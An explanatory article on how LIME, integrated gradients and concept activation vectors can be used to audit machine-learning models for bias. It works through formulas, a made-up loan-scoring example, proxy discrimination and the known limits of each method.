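# LIME, integrated gradients and concept activation vectors as tools for detecting bias in model decisions

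## What counts as a biased decision, and what an explanation can say about it

LIME, integrated gradients and concept activation vectors are methods for explaining what a machine-learning model's decision depended on. Researchers introduced them between 2016 and 2018, and others soon used them to check whether models that score loan applicants, sort CVs or flag hateful comments rely on race, gender or another characteristic they should not use. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the model near one input with a much simpler model. Integrated gradients divides a prediction among the parts of the input by tracking how the score changes between a reference input and the real one. A concept activation vector represents a human idea, such as "woman", as a direction in the space of numbers that a neural network computes between input and output.

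People need such methods because they usually cannot find the answer by inspecting the model itself. A trained model is a mathematical function, which in a neural network may have billions of adjustable numbers, none labelled with anything like "income" or "gender". Only the features, the separate pieces of the input such as a word or a column in an application form, have names that a person would recognise.

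### Explaining a model after training

All three methods produce post hoc explanations, which are computed after training and account for a model's decision without changing the model. *xai_evals* (2025), which describes a framework for testing explanation methods, uses the term in this sense. But Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, reserve "post hoc" for methods that look only at a model's inputs and outputs. They therefore class integrated gradients as "self-explaining" because it uses the model's internal structure, yet they class concept activation vectors as post hoc even though these use it too. The broader sense avoids this awkward split.

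An explanation of this kind comes from a second computation, separate from the one that produced the decision, and it can be wrong. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that post hoc methods are not guaranteed to be stable or faithful. A faithful explanation matches what the model computes. Scoring an explanation for faithfulness requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what the model relies on, and nobody has this for most deployed models.

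Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation concerns one decision, such as the refusal of a particular applicant. LIME and integrated gradients both produce local explanations in the form of a feature attribution, a list of numbers that measure how much each feature contributed to the prediction. A global explanation concerns a whole class of decisions or the whole model. Concept activation vectors provide one through the TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors") score, which is the share of a class's inputs for which a small shift towards the concept raises the model's score for that class.

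Local methods dominate in language processing. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) classed 46 of the 50 papers it covered as local. Balkır and colleagues point out that this makes bias harder to find. The auditor has to choose which decisions to examine, and so has to suspect a particular bias before starting. It is also hard to know how far a pattern found in, say, ten explained refusals extends to other decisions.

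### Protected attributes, proxies and spurious signals

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, gender or religion, on which decisions should not depend. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars employers from basing decisions on race or sex, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act sets a similar rule for lenders.

Deleting the protected attribute from the data rarely prevents bias, because a learning algorithm can reconstruct it from the remaining columns. A feature, or set of features, that carries information about a protected attribute is called a proxy. *Fairness in Deep Learning* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives ZIP code and surname as proxies for race, and notes that many ordinary words in a text hint at the writer's gender. Some proxies are invisible to people. The same review mentions a network that could tell patients' sex from a photograph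 of the retina, which eye doctors cannot do.

A feature can be a stronger or weaker proxy for a protected attribute. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, surveys the competing definitions and observes that there are many ways to measure the association between the two. An auditor who tries many of these measures will find that many features qualify as proxies on at least one. Features that each look innocent can also form a proxy together.

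A spurious signal is an input pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. If most comments naming a certain religion in a training set happen to be hateful, a model may learn to flag the name itself, and will then flag harmless comments too. This spurious signal concerns a protected group, but others don't. For example, a hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray can mislead a diagnostic model. Some biased patterns, in turn, are not spurious. Balkır and colleagues give the example of the correlation between gender and occupation, which reflects how jobs are really distributed and will appear again in new data. A search for accidental patterns would miss this correlation, so whoever builds a model has to decide not to reproduce it.

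### Measuring unfairness between groups and for one person

Group unfairness is a difference between groups in a rate such as accuracy, approvals or false positives. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, who study the detection of hate speech, measure it by adding up how far each group lies from the average of the groups:

Disp = |m₁ − m̄| + |m₂ − m̄| + … + |mₖ − m̄|

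Here m₁ to mₖ are the values of the chosen rate for the k groups, and m̄ is their average. With two groups, the sum is the gap between their rates. If a lender approves 70% of one group and 50% of another, the average is 60%, each group lies 10 points away from it, and Disp is 20 points. The choice of rate matters because a model generally cannot equalise all the relevant rates at once when groups differ, for example, in how often they repay. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) recall this result from earlier impossibility theorems.

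Individual unfairness is the change in a prediction when only the group mentioned in, or attached to, the input is swapped. For a comment x, Wang and colleagues replace the words that name its group with words for each of the other groups, and compute

IU(x) = | f(x) − average of f(x′) over the swapped versions x′ |

where f is the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted for the original comment. If the model is 90% sure that a comment is toxic, and 60% sure once "Black" becomes "white", IU is 0.3. The averaging has a side effect when there are three groups or more. A comment that scores 0.7 as written, and 0.9 and 0.5 after the two possible swaps, gets an IU of zero, although both swaps changed the prediction.

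The two measures can move in opposite directions, so whether a change makes a model less biased can depend on which one is used. Wang and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used language model, to detect toxic online comments, then tried to reduce its racial bias by adding training examples with the group words swapped. Average individual unfairness fell from 3.17 to 0.50, but the gap between the two racial groups in false negatives (toxic comments that the model missed) widened from about 10 points to more than 18.

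### From an influential feature to a biased decision

To show that a feature has made a model's decisions discriminatory, an auditor has to establish a chain of four links:

1. The feature influenced the decision.
2. The feature is a protected attribute, or stands in for one.
3. The use of the feature is unjustified.
4. A group fares worse as a result.

Much of this comes from *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017). The paper says a model uses a proxy when some quantity inside it is strongly associated with a protected group and also has a causal effect on the output. It leaves the question of whether that use is acceptable to human judgement, which no algorithm supplies. Tschantz treats the final outcome for the group as a separate element, and notes that a model can use a proxy and also produce unequal outcomes without the proxy use causing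 them, which is why the list includes the words "as a result".

Datta and colleagues give the example of a bank that decides on home loans by ZIP code, in a city with two mostly white and two mostly Black ZIP codes. If the bank lends only in the two white ones, it is using ZIP code in place of race. If it lends in one white and one Black ZIP code, perhaps because both are suburban, ZIP code still determines every decision, but the grouping is unrelated to race. A high attribution score for ZIP code would not distinguish between these two policies. In another variant, the bank hides its use of race by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing. Approval then no longer correlates with race, so comparing approval rates would not reveal that the bank still sorts applicants by a stand-in for race.

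Surname and ZIP code can contribute most to a loan model's prediction without the model discriminating by race, as in the example of the bank that lends in the two suburbs. This contradicts Du and colleagues, who write that one can assert racial discrimination from such contributions. A low attribution for race does not show that a model is fair, either. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) reviewed 175 articles for *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* and found some that made this inference. A model with a low attribution for race can still produce unequal group outcomes, because other features may carry the same information. And where groups differ on average in, say, credit risk, a model may have to take group membership into account to approve them at equal rates.

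Justification is the least technical of the four links, and explanation methods help least with it. Datta and colleagues note that US courts have not treated hairstyle as a proxy for race, even where the two correlate strongly. A business necessity can also excuse features that would otherwise be suspect. Sometimes using a protected attribute even helps the disadvantaged group. Deck and colleagues give the example of admission tests. Applicants with money can pay for coaching and retakes, so the same score may predict different college results in different groups, and a model that uses group membership can adjust for this.

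American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, the intentional and direct use of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, describes as a policy with discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. A disparate impact case starts from unequal outcomes and works back towards their cause. Such cases have become harder to bring over credit decisions. According to the law firm Cooley's note *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the federal consumer finance regulator removed disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act with effect from July 21, 2026. Two organisations sued in October to restore it and other protections. If the new rule stands, claims under that act will depend more on what information a lender's model used and less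 on how its approvals were distributed across groups.

LIME, integrated gradients and concept activation vectors provide direct evidence only that something influenced the model. Even when an auditor chooses "woman" as the concept in order to test a protected attribute, the link between the concept activation vector and that attribute depends on the example images the auditor picks, and the vector may capture long hair or make-up as much as gender. Balkır and colleagues see a more general mismatch between explanation methods, which examine how a model decides, and fairness measures, almost all of which examine only outcomes.

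### A loan score with a known penalty

An invented lender makes the distinctions easier to check. It scores applicants with the function

F(i, p) = i × (1 − 0.5p)

where i is income, scaled from 0 to 1, and p is 1 if the applicant lives in a district that the lender has marked, and 0 otherwise. Living in a marked district halves the score. An applicant with i = 0.8 and p = 1 gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The same person at an address outside the district would get 0.8.

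The formula is the ground truth, so we know that the district matters, but how much it matters depends on the applicant's income. The penalty is half the income i, so it is 0.4 points for this applicant, 0.1 for someone with an income of 0.2, and zero for someone with an income of zero. Local explanations for different applicants can therefore differ on how much the district matters and all be correct.

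The formula shows only how the inputs influence the score. It contains nothing about who lives in the marked district or why the lender marked it, so it cannot show whether p stands in for race or whether any group ends up with lower scores. If only the applicant's race is changed, the individual unfairness of F with respect to race is zero, because race is not an input. If the change also moves the applicant into or out of the marked district, the score changes by 0.4. Deck and colleagues object that tests that flip a protected attribute and hold all else fixed ignore the ties between that attribute and the other features.

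### What access each method needs

LIME needs only the model's scores for altered applications, so an auditor can use it on any type of model without access to its internals. Integrated gradients needs gradients, the rates at which the score changes as each input changes slightly. For the applicant above, these are 0.5 for income and −0.4 for the district. The auditor must therefore have the model itself or an interface that returns gradients. A model whose score changes in jumps, such as a decision tree, has no useful gradients. Concept activation vectors require the most access, because the auditor needs a neural network's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes at some layer, and the gradients of the score with respect to them. F has no inner layers, so the method could not be used unless someone built a network that computes the same score.

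Access to the model affects what an audit can rule out, as well as who can carry it out. Popoola and Sheppard argue that for any explanation method that uses only inputs and outputs, there are two models, one with a fair decision process and one with an unfair process, that the method explains identically. Their example is a model that behaves well on the inputs an auditor submits and differently on real applicants. They conclude that no post hoc explanation can certify a fair process. The argument as they sketch it applies to LIME, but not to integrated gradients or concept activation vectors, which use more than the model's outputs.

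## How LIME works

LIME explains one decision by altering the input many times, recording the model's score for each altered version, and fitting a simple formula to those scores. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), reasoning that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near a single input.

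### Breaking the input into parts

LIME starts by dividing the input into parts that a person would recognise, which Ribeiro and colleagues call the interpretable representation. The parts are distinct words in a text, superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels) in an image, and columns in a table. Each part gets a 1 if it is present and a 0 if it is absent, so the original input x becomes a string of ones, x′. The model may work with different features. For example, a neural network typically turns each word into a long list of numbers, but the explanation still concerns words.

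"Absent" means something different for each kind of data. In a text, LIME deletes every occurrence of the word. In an image, it paints over the patch, by default with the patch's average colour. A column in a table has no obvious absent state, since every applicant has some value for income. Garreau and von Luxburg explain in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) that the standard software divides the values in each numeric column into four bins with equal shares of the data. In an altered application, income counts as present if it falls in the same bin as the real income, and as absent otherwise.

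### Sampling, weighting and fitting

Next, LIME draws N altered versions of the input. For each one, the original design randomly picks how many parts to keep, then which ones, and records the result as a string of ones and zeros, z′. LIME converts z′ back into an ordinary input z, such as a comment with some words deleted, and queries the model for the score f(z). For a classifier, f(z) is the probability of the class the auditor is asking about. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 queries to explain a prediction by a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by a large image network took about ten minutes.

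Altered versions that stay close to the original count for more. LIME weights each one with an exponential kernel,

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a distance between the two inputs and σ is the kernel width. The original input has D = 0 and weight 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as D grows. With a small σ only near neighbours matter, while a large σ gives almost all versions the same weight.

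LIME then looks for the surrogate model g, from a family G of simple models, that solves

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

with L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum over the altered versions measures how badly the surrogate reproduces the model's scores, giving the most weight to errors near the original. Ω(g) penalises complexity. The framework allows any family of simple models, but Ribeiro and colleagues chose linear ones, in which g adds up one coefficient for each part that is present. They set Ω to zero for surrogates with at most K non-zero coefficients and to infinity for all others, so an explanation can include at most K parts.

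Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so LIME approximates them with Lasso, a regression whose penalty on large coefficients pushes most of them to exactly zero. It relaxes the penalty until K parts have nonzero coefficients, then fits the coefficients of those parts by weighted least squares. A positive coefficient means the score tends to be higher when the part is present, and a negative one means it tends to be lower.

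Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough that the words behind each prediction were known. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs, using at most ten words for any one prediction. On average, LIME's explanations included more than 90% of the words the models used. This is good evidence that LIME finds the right words in simple models. The result doesn't show whether LIME's coefficients have the right size or sign, which an auditor also needs to know.

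LIME also exposed a spurious signal in a less artificial case. A classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was right 94% of the time, but for one post LIME listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the influential words. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier of huskies and wolves that Ribeiro and colleagues showed to people similarly relied on snow.

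### The loan applicant at different kernel widths

The invented lender's formula, F(i, p) = i × (1 − 0.5p), has only two inputs, so a reader can work out LIME's answer by hand. Let "absent" mean 0. The applicant with an income of 0.8 in a marked district then has four possible versions:

- income and district both present: 0.4
- district removed: 0.8
- income removed: 0
- both removed: 0

If all four versions have equal weight, each coefficient is the difference between two averages. The average is 0.6 for versions with income and 0 for those without it, so income's coefficient is +0.6. The average is 0.2 for versions with the district and 0.4 for those without it, so the district's coefficient is −0.2.

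Now suppose that each removed feature halves a version's weight. The kernel does this at a width of about 1.2 if D² is the number of removed features. The weights become 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, and the fit gives income about +0.53 and the district about −0.27. More generally, if each removal multiplies the weight by r, the coefficients are

income: (0.4 + 0.8r) / (1 + r)

district: −0.4 / (1 + r)

As the kernel narrows, r approaches 0, and the coefficients approach +0.4 and −0.4.

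| Effect of each removal on a version's weight | Income | District | Surrogate's score for the applicant (true score 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.60 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| Halves it | +0.53 | −0.27 | 0.44 |
| Cuts it almost to zero | +0.40 | −0.40 | 0.40 |

As the kernel narrows, the district's apparent weight doubles and goes from a third of income's weight to equal to it, although the lender's formula never changes. This happens because the district's penalty depends on income. A wide kernel averages the penalties at incomes of 0.8 and zero, while a narrow one relies mostly on the penalty at the applicant's actual income. A lender who wanted the district to look minor could choose the wide kernel and still report a correct calculation. Limiting the explanation to one feature would remove the district entirely, because income has the larger coefficient at any positive r.

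The limit of +0.4 and −0.4 assumes no penalty on the coefficients, but the standard software adds a small one that pulls them all towards zero. With a very narrow kernel, almost every altered version has negligible weight, so the penalty dominates and the coefficients shrink almost to zero. Narrowing the kernel as far as possible is therefore not a safe rule either.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derives KernelSHAP from a rule in game theory for sharing a payoff among players. KernelSHAP fits the same kind of regression as LIME but drops the complexity penalty and uses a kernel that forces the attributions to add up to the difference between the actual score and the score with every feature absent. For this applicant, the attributions are +0.6 and −0.2, which add up to 0.4. LIME's equal-weight fit has the same two coefficients plus a constant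 of 0.1.

### Choosing which decisions to explain

Few auditors have time to read thousands of explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added SP-LIME ("submodular pick"), which selects a small set of cases whose explanations together cover the most important features. It first explains every available case and stores the absolute values of the coefficients in a table W, with a row for each of the n cases and a column for each feature. The overall importance of feature j is

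Iⱼ = √(W₁ⱼ + W₂ⱼ + … + Wₙⱼ)

The coverage of a set of cases is the sum of Iⱼ over all features that appear in at least one of their explanations. A case that only repeats features from cases already in the set adds no coverage. The auditor decides how many explanations to read, and SP-LIME fills the set one case at a time, always adding the case that raises coverage most. Finding the best set is computationally intractable, but this greedy procedure always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

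Ribeiro and colleagues used simulated users to test whether explanations help people choose the better of two models. They added ten artificial features that predicted the label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests whose accuracy was almost equal on the validation data but differed by at least five percentage points on the test data. The simulated user distrusted any prediction whose explanation included an artificial feature, and chose the model with fewer such predictions. When the user saw only a few explanations, it chose the better model much more often if SP-LIME had selected the cases than if they were selected at random.

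SP-LIME reduces the auditor's dependence on a prior suspicion, which Balkır and colleagues saw as a weakness of local methods. But it gives higher importance to features that affect many predictions. Suppose a common word has a coefficient of 0.1 in 400 comments, while the name of a small religious group has a coefficient of 0.5 in two. Their importances are about 6.3 (√40) and 1. SP-LIME would probably show the religious term late, or not at all if the auditor reads only a few explanations. It is therefore most likely to miss bias against small groups.

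### What the coefficients measure

Damien Garreau and co-authors have worked out the values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of altered versions grows. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) began with linear models and a slightly simplified version of LIME for tables, and proved that each coefficient is proportional to the model's gradient for that feature. If the model ignores a feature, the gradient is zero, so with enough samples the feature's coefficient is close to zero.

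However, the constant of proportionality differs between features because it depends on where the applicant's value lies relative to the bins. Garreau and von Luxburg give the example of a model with ten features that computes 10x₁ − 10x₂. The two features it uses matter equally, but LIME gave them coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. When they reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. They advise against reading much into the size of the coefficients. An auditor who ranks features by coefficient can get the order wrong even for a linear model.

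In their second paper, Garreau and von Luxburg analysed the standard LIME software for tabular data. Columns the model doesn't use again get coefficients of zero, apart from sampling noise, and for linear models the kernel width no longer affects the coefficients. But because the software sorts values into bins, two applicants who share a bin in every column get the same explanation even if their scores differ, and a small pay rise that moves one of them into the next bin can change that applicant's explanation abruptly.

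The number of bins also affects the coefficients. With a wide kernel, a coefficient compares the average score when the feature is in the applicant's own bin with the average when it is in the other bins. For someone in the middle of the range, the two averages can be equal, which makes the coefficient zero. Suppose the lender's applicants have incomes spread evenly from 0 to 1, half of the sampled versions fall in a marked district, and the applicant earns 0.6 and lives in a marked district. With four bins, LIME gives income a coefficient of +0.125 and the district −0.25. With three bins, income gets zero, although it multiplies the entire score. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same effect in a ten-feature linear model, where going from four bins to five reduced nearly every coefficient to zero.

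For non-linear models, changing the kernel width can reverse a coefficient's sign. Garreau and von Luxburg saw this in a model trained on wine data. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, saw it for the word "came", which counted against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. The default is 0.25, and they know of no principled way to choose a width. The kernel's shape also matters: according to *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of the KernelSHAP paper, KernelSHAP's kernel and LIME's divide non-linear effects quite differently among the features. An auditor who reports that a column counted against an applicant should therefore check that the sign stays the same when the width changes.

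LIME does better on text, where it needs no bins. Mardaoui and Garreau studied linear models that use TF-IDF, a measure that is high for words that are frequent in one document and rare elsewhere. For these models, LIME's coefficient for a word is roughly 1.36 times the product of the model's weight for that word and the word's TF-IDF value. The factor is the same for every word, so it doesn't change their ranking. In small decision trees, LIME gives large coefficients to the words that decide the outcome and values near zero to the others.

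LIME deletes words from a text but doesn't substitute others. It measures how removing "Black" from a comment changes the model's output, whereas individual unfairness concerns how replacing "Black" with "white" changes it. If a model scored every mention of race as equally toxic, LIME would give "Black" a large coefficient, but the individual unfairness for that swap would be zero.

On images, LIME randomly keeps or paints over each patch with equal probability. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, showed that with a wide kernel, a patch's coefficient is the model's average score when the patch is visible minus the average when it is hidden. They also examined a simple detector that outputs 1 if a certain shape is lit up and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies within one patch, that patch has a coefficient of 1. Each extra patch the shape extends into roughly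 halves the coefficients, so when a shape covers four patches, each has a coefficient of about 1/8. The coefficients are halved even if only a sliver of the shape crosses into another patch. A visual cue to gender that extends over several patches could look unimportant for this reason alone.

Garreau and Mardaoui also compared LIME with integrated gradients, whose pixel values they summed within each patch. They took each method's top five patches and divided the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. This overlap was 0.99 for a network with a single hidden layer but only 0.35 for InceptionV3, a large image classifier. Random choices would give about 0.05. At 0.35, the two lists share two or three patches, so an auditor's findings on a complex model may depend on which method they chose.

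### Random samples and impossible applicants

LIME can query every version of an applicant when there are only two features, but 20 features give more than a million versions, so it queries a random few thousand. Two runs on the same applicant therefore give somewhat different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise because of the kernel's weighting, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) concludes that users should not overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation.

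LIME's coefficients stabilize as samples accumulate, but the theorem that shows this gives a very weak guarantee. For text, the required number of samples grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with a factor that depends on the kernel width. At the default width, that factor alone exceeds 10⁶⁹. The theorem describes the worst case, and LIME does much better in practice. When Mardaoui and Garreau ran it 100 times on a restaurant review, with 5,000 samples each time, the words that decided the outcome stood out clearly from the rest.

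Noise matters most for features with small coefficients. If the coefficient for a protected attribute is about the size of the noise, the attribute may appear in the explanation from one run and not the next. The remedy is to repeat the run, use more samples, and report the spread as well as the average, although this requires more queries.

Many of the altered inputs resemble no real person, and drawing more samples does not fix this. The loan applicant with zero income is a mild case. The standard software for tables samples each column separately, so, as Garreau and von Luxburg point out, the samples do not preserve correlations between columns. The software can produce a 22-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The model had no such people in its training data, so its scores for them may be arbitrary, but LIME still fits the surrogate to those scores.

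Independent sampling is a particular problem for a bias audit because it breaks up the combinations of columns that together form a proxy. The strange inputs it produces are also easy to recognise, so a dishonest lender could build the kind of model that Popoola and Sheppard describe, which behaves well only under audit.

### Traits that no single part carries

Some influences on a prediction cannot appear in LIME's explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels any sepia-toned photograph "retro". The tint covers the whole image, so the presence or absence of particular patches cannot explain the prediction.

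Skin tone raises a similar problem, and LIME's default of filling each hidden patch with its average colour makes it worse. For a linear model, Garreau and Mardaoui showed that a patch's coefficient is the sum, over its pixels, of the model's weight for the pixel times the difference between the pixel and the fill colour. A model that scores portraits by the average brightness of the face uses skin tone directly. But all pixels within a patch of the face have the same weight, and their differences from the patch's average add up to zero, so every patch wholly inside the face gets a coefficient of zero. Filling the patches with black would reveal the dependence, but an auditor would have to think of changing the default.

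LIME's explanations have similar gaps for text. A writer's dialect can show in grammar and word order as much as in vocabulary. If a model gives lower scores to text in a particular dialect, LIME may assign a small share of the effect to each of many ordinary words, none of which looks suspicious.

### What recent variants change

These weaknesses have led to many modified versions of LIME. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of these versions, classifies them by the step they alter and the problem they address. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) list more than a dozen in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*. DLIME, for instance, replaces random sampling with a deterministic procedure, so repeated runs agree. MeLIME uses the data to define the neighbourhood it samples from, and OptiLIME searches for a kernel width that balances a close fit against stability.

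Bouyahia and Kalogeratos change the surrogate in their method, NDT-LIME. It fits an ordinary decision tree to the altered versions, converts the tree into a small neural network with softened splits, and trains the network to match the model's scores more closely. On several standard tabular datasets, it reproduced those scores better than the usual surrogates did but needed more computation. A tree can represent interactions that a linear formula cannot. For the loan applicant, even an ordinary tree would reproduce all four scores exactly and show that the district affects the score only for people with an income.

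R² measures a surrogate's success as the share of the variation in the model's scores that it reproduces, but it has limits as a guide for auditors. The linear surrogate with equal weights reaches an R² of 0.91 on the loan applicant's four versions, yet it assigns the district only half of its real effect on that applicant. R² also compares the surrogate with the model on the altered versions, so a surrogate can score well by matching the model's behaviour towards people who could not exist.

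In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) address the problem of unrealistic image inputs with a variant of LIME called LILI. It uses an image-generating network, LaMa, to fill each removed patch with a plausible continuation of its surroundings. On a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower scores mean more realistic images, LILI scored 6.7 and ordinary LIME 30.5. An earlier variant with an older generator scored 56.5, so generated fillings are not always more realistic than plain colour. In one photograph of a sticking plaster, LILI identified the plaster as the most important patch, while eight simpler ways of filling the gaps did not.

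Realistic filling can also mislead, because the generator may restore what was removed. Lindl and colleagues noticed that LaMa sometimes did this using traces of the object left at the edge of the patch, and they solved the problem by enlarging the removed area by a few pixels. In a portrait, though, clues can come from anywhere in the face. If LIME removes a woman's long hair and the generator puts it back because the rest of her face looks female, the model's score will barely change, and hair will seem not to matter.

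## How integrated gradients works

Integrated gradients explains a prediction by gradually changing a reference input, called the baseline, into the real input. Along the way, it measures how strongly each feature affects the model's score, then adds up these effects. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method for neural networks. Unlike LIME, it uses no random sampling, so repeated runs with the same baseline give the same result.

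### Why the gradient at the input is not enough

The simplest way to explain a prediction would be to report each feature's gradient at the input. But a gradient reflects only very small changes, so this fails when the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, returns its argument if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The function f equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. Only x can account for this rise, yet the gradient at 2 is zero because the function is flat there.

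A trained network's output often levels off while its input is still changing. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) plots an image classifier's output as a baseline image gradually turns into a photograph. The score for the correct class rises early and then barely changes. A model that screens CVs could behave similarly. If two mentions of women's organisations already push an applicant's score to its minimum, a slight change to either mention has no effect, and the gradients are close to zero even though those words decided the outcome.

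Integrated gradients handles the example correctly. The slope of f is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which is the whole rise in f. LIME does not guarantee this, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, because all its altered inputs may lie in the flat region.

### Adding up gradients along a path

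For an input x and a baseline b, the attribution of feature j is

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point b + α(x − b) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the feature's average gradient along that line, and the factor in front is the change in the feature's value from baseline to input.

Software approximates the integral with m equally spaced steps:

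IGⱼ ≈ (xⱼ − bⱼ) × (1/m) × Σ ∂F/∂xⱼ (b + (k/m)(x − b)), summed over k = 1, …, m

The attributions should add up to F(x) − F(b), the difference between the scores at the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this total and using more steps if it is too far off. They usually came within 5% of the correct value with 20 to 300 steps, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

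The invented lender's formula, F(i, p) = i × (1 − 0.5p), shows how the check works. For the applicant with an income of 0.8 in a marked district, and a baseline of (0, 0), the gradient for income falls steadily from 1 to 0.5 along the path. Its average is 0.75, so the attribution for income is 0.8 × 0.75 = +0.6. The gradient for the district goes steadily from 0 to −0.4, with an average of −0.2, so the attribution for the district is 1 × (−0.2) = −0.2. The two attributions add up to 0.4, the applicant's score.

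A single step uses only the gradients at the applicant and gives attributions of +0.4 and −0.4, which add up to zero instead of 0.4. With 20 steps the attributions are +0.59 and −0.21, and their total of 0.38 is 5% short. The check can therefore detect too few steps but not an unsuitable baseline, because the exact attributions add up correctly for any baseline.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues found no experiment that could separate the faults of an explanation method from those of the model it explains. They therefore started from axioms, properties that any good attribution method should have:

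- **Sensitivity.** If the input and baseline differ in only one feature and have different scores, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. A second part requires that a feature the model ignores gets zero.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, however their insides differ.
- **Linearity.** If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
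- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to F(x) − F(b).
- **Symmetry.** If swapping two features never changes the score, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

The second part of sensitivity matters most for a bias audit, because it guarantees that race gets an attribution of zero if the model ignores it. But an attribution of zero does not show that the model ignores race. Suppose a model adds (i − 0.5) × p to an applicant's score, where i is income and p is 1 for members of some group and 0 for everyone else. Membership then lowers the score if income is below 0.5 and raises it if income is above 0.5. For a member with an income of 1 and a baseline of (0, 0), the gradients for p are negative on the first half of the path and positive on the second, so they cancel. The attribution for p is zero, although membership adds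 0.5 to this person's score. Sensitivity does not prevent this, because two features differ from the baseline. Completeness and linearity do not prevent it either, and later work proved their limits more generally.

Integrated gradients can also give similar people quite different explanations. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that for networks with ReLU components, there may be no limit on how fast the attributions change relative to the input. There is a limit if the network's gradients change smoothly enough.

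### Is integrated gradients the only method that satisfies them?

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is unique by making two claims, both of which turned out to be false as stated. The first was that only path methods, which add up gradients along a path from baseline to input, satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the second part of sensitivity. They took this from a theorem in economics about sharing the cost of a project among its participants. The second was that among methods using a single path, only the one that follows a straight line satisfies symmetry.

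Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, disproved the claim that only a straight path preserves symmetry. Symmetry restricts the path only when two features are equal at both its start and its end, so the path can curve otherwise. They constructed a curved path that preserves symmetry but saw no reason to prefer it to a straight line. They also corrected the proof of completeness, which had assumed only that the model has a gradient almost everywhere. The function max(x, y) meets that condition but has no gradient anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Completeness holds for ordinary networks as long as the gradient exists at almost every point on the path.

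Lundstrom and colleagues disproved the first claim. The theorem from economics assumes that costs never fall as demands grow, whereas a model's score can fall as a feature increases. Without that assumption, methods whose paths double back also satisfy the axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the result by adding an axiom that no feature gets a negative attribution if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its actual value never lowers the score. For models with smooth gradients, the methods that remain are averages over paths that never double back.

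*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) again shows that integrated gradients is unique, under several different sets of axioms. For example, among methods that use a single path without doubling back, only integrated gradients both satisfies symmetry and gives the same attributions when a feature's units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius.

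If a model multiplies features, integrated gradients divides the product among them in proportion to their powers, with each feature measured from its baseline value. The lender's formula can be written as i − 0.5ip. From the baseline (0, 0), the first term gives income +0.8. The second term, the district penalty, is −0.4 for this applicant. Because i and p both have a power of 1, half of the penalty is attributed to income, and the district gets only −0.2.

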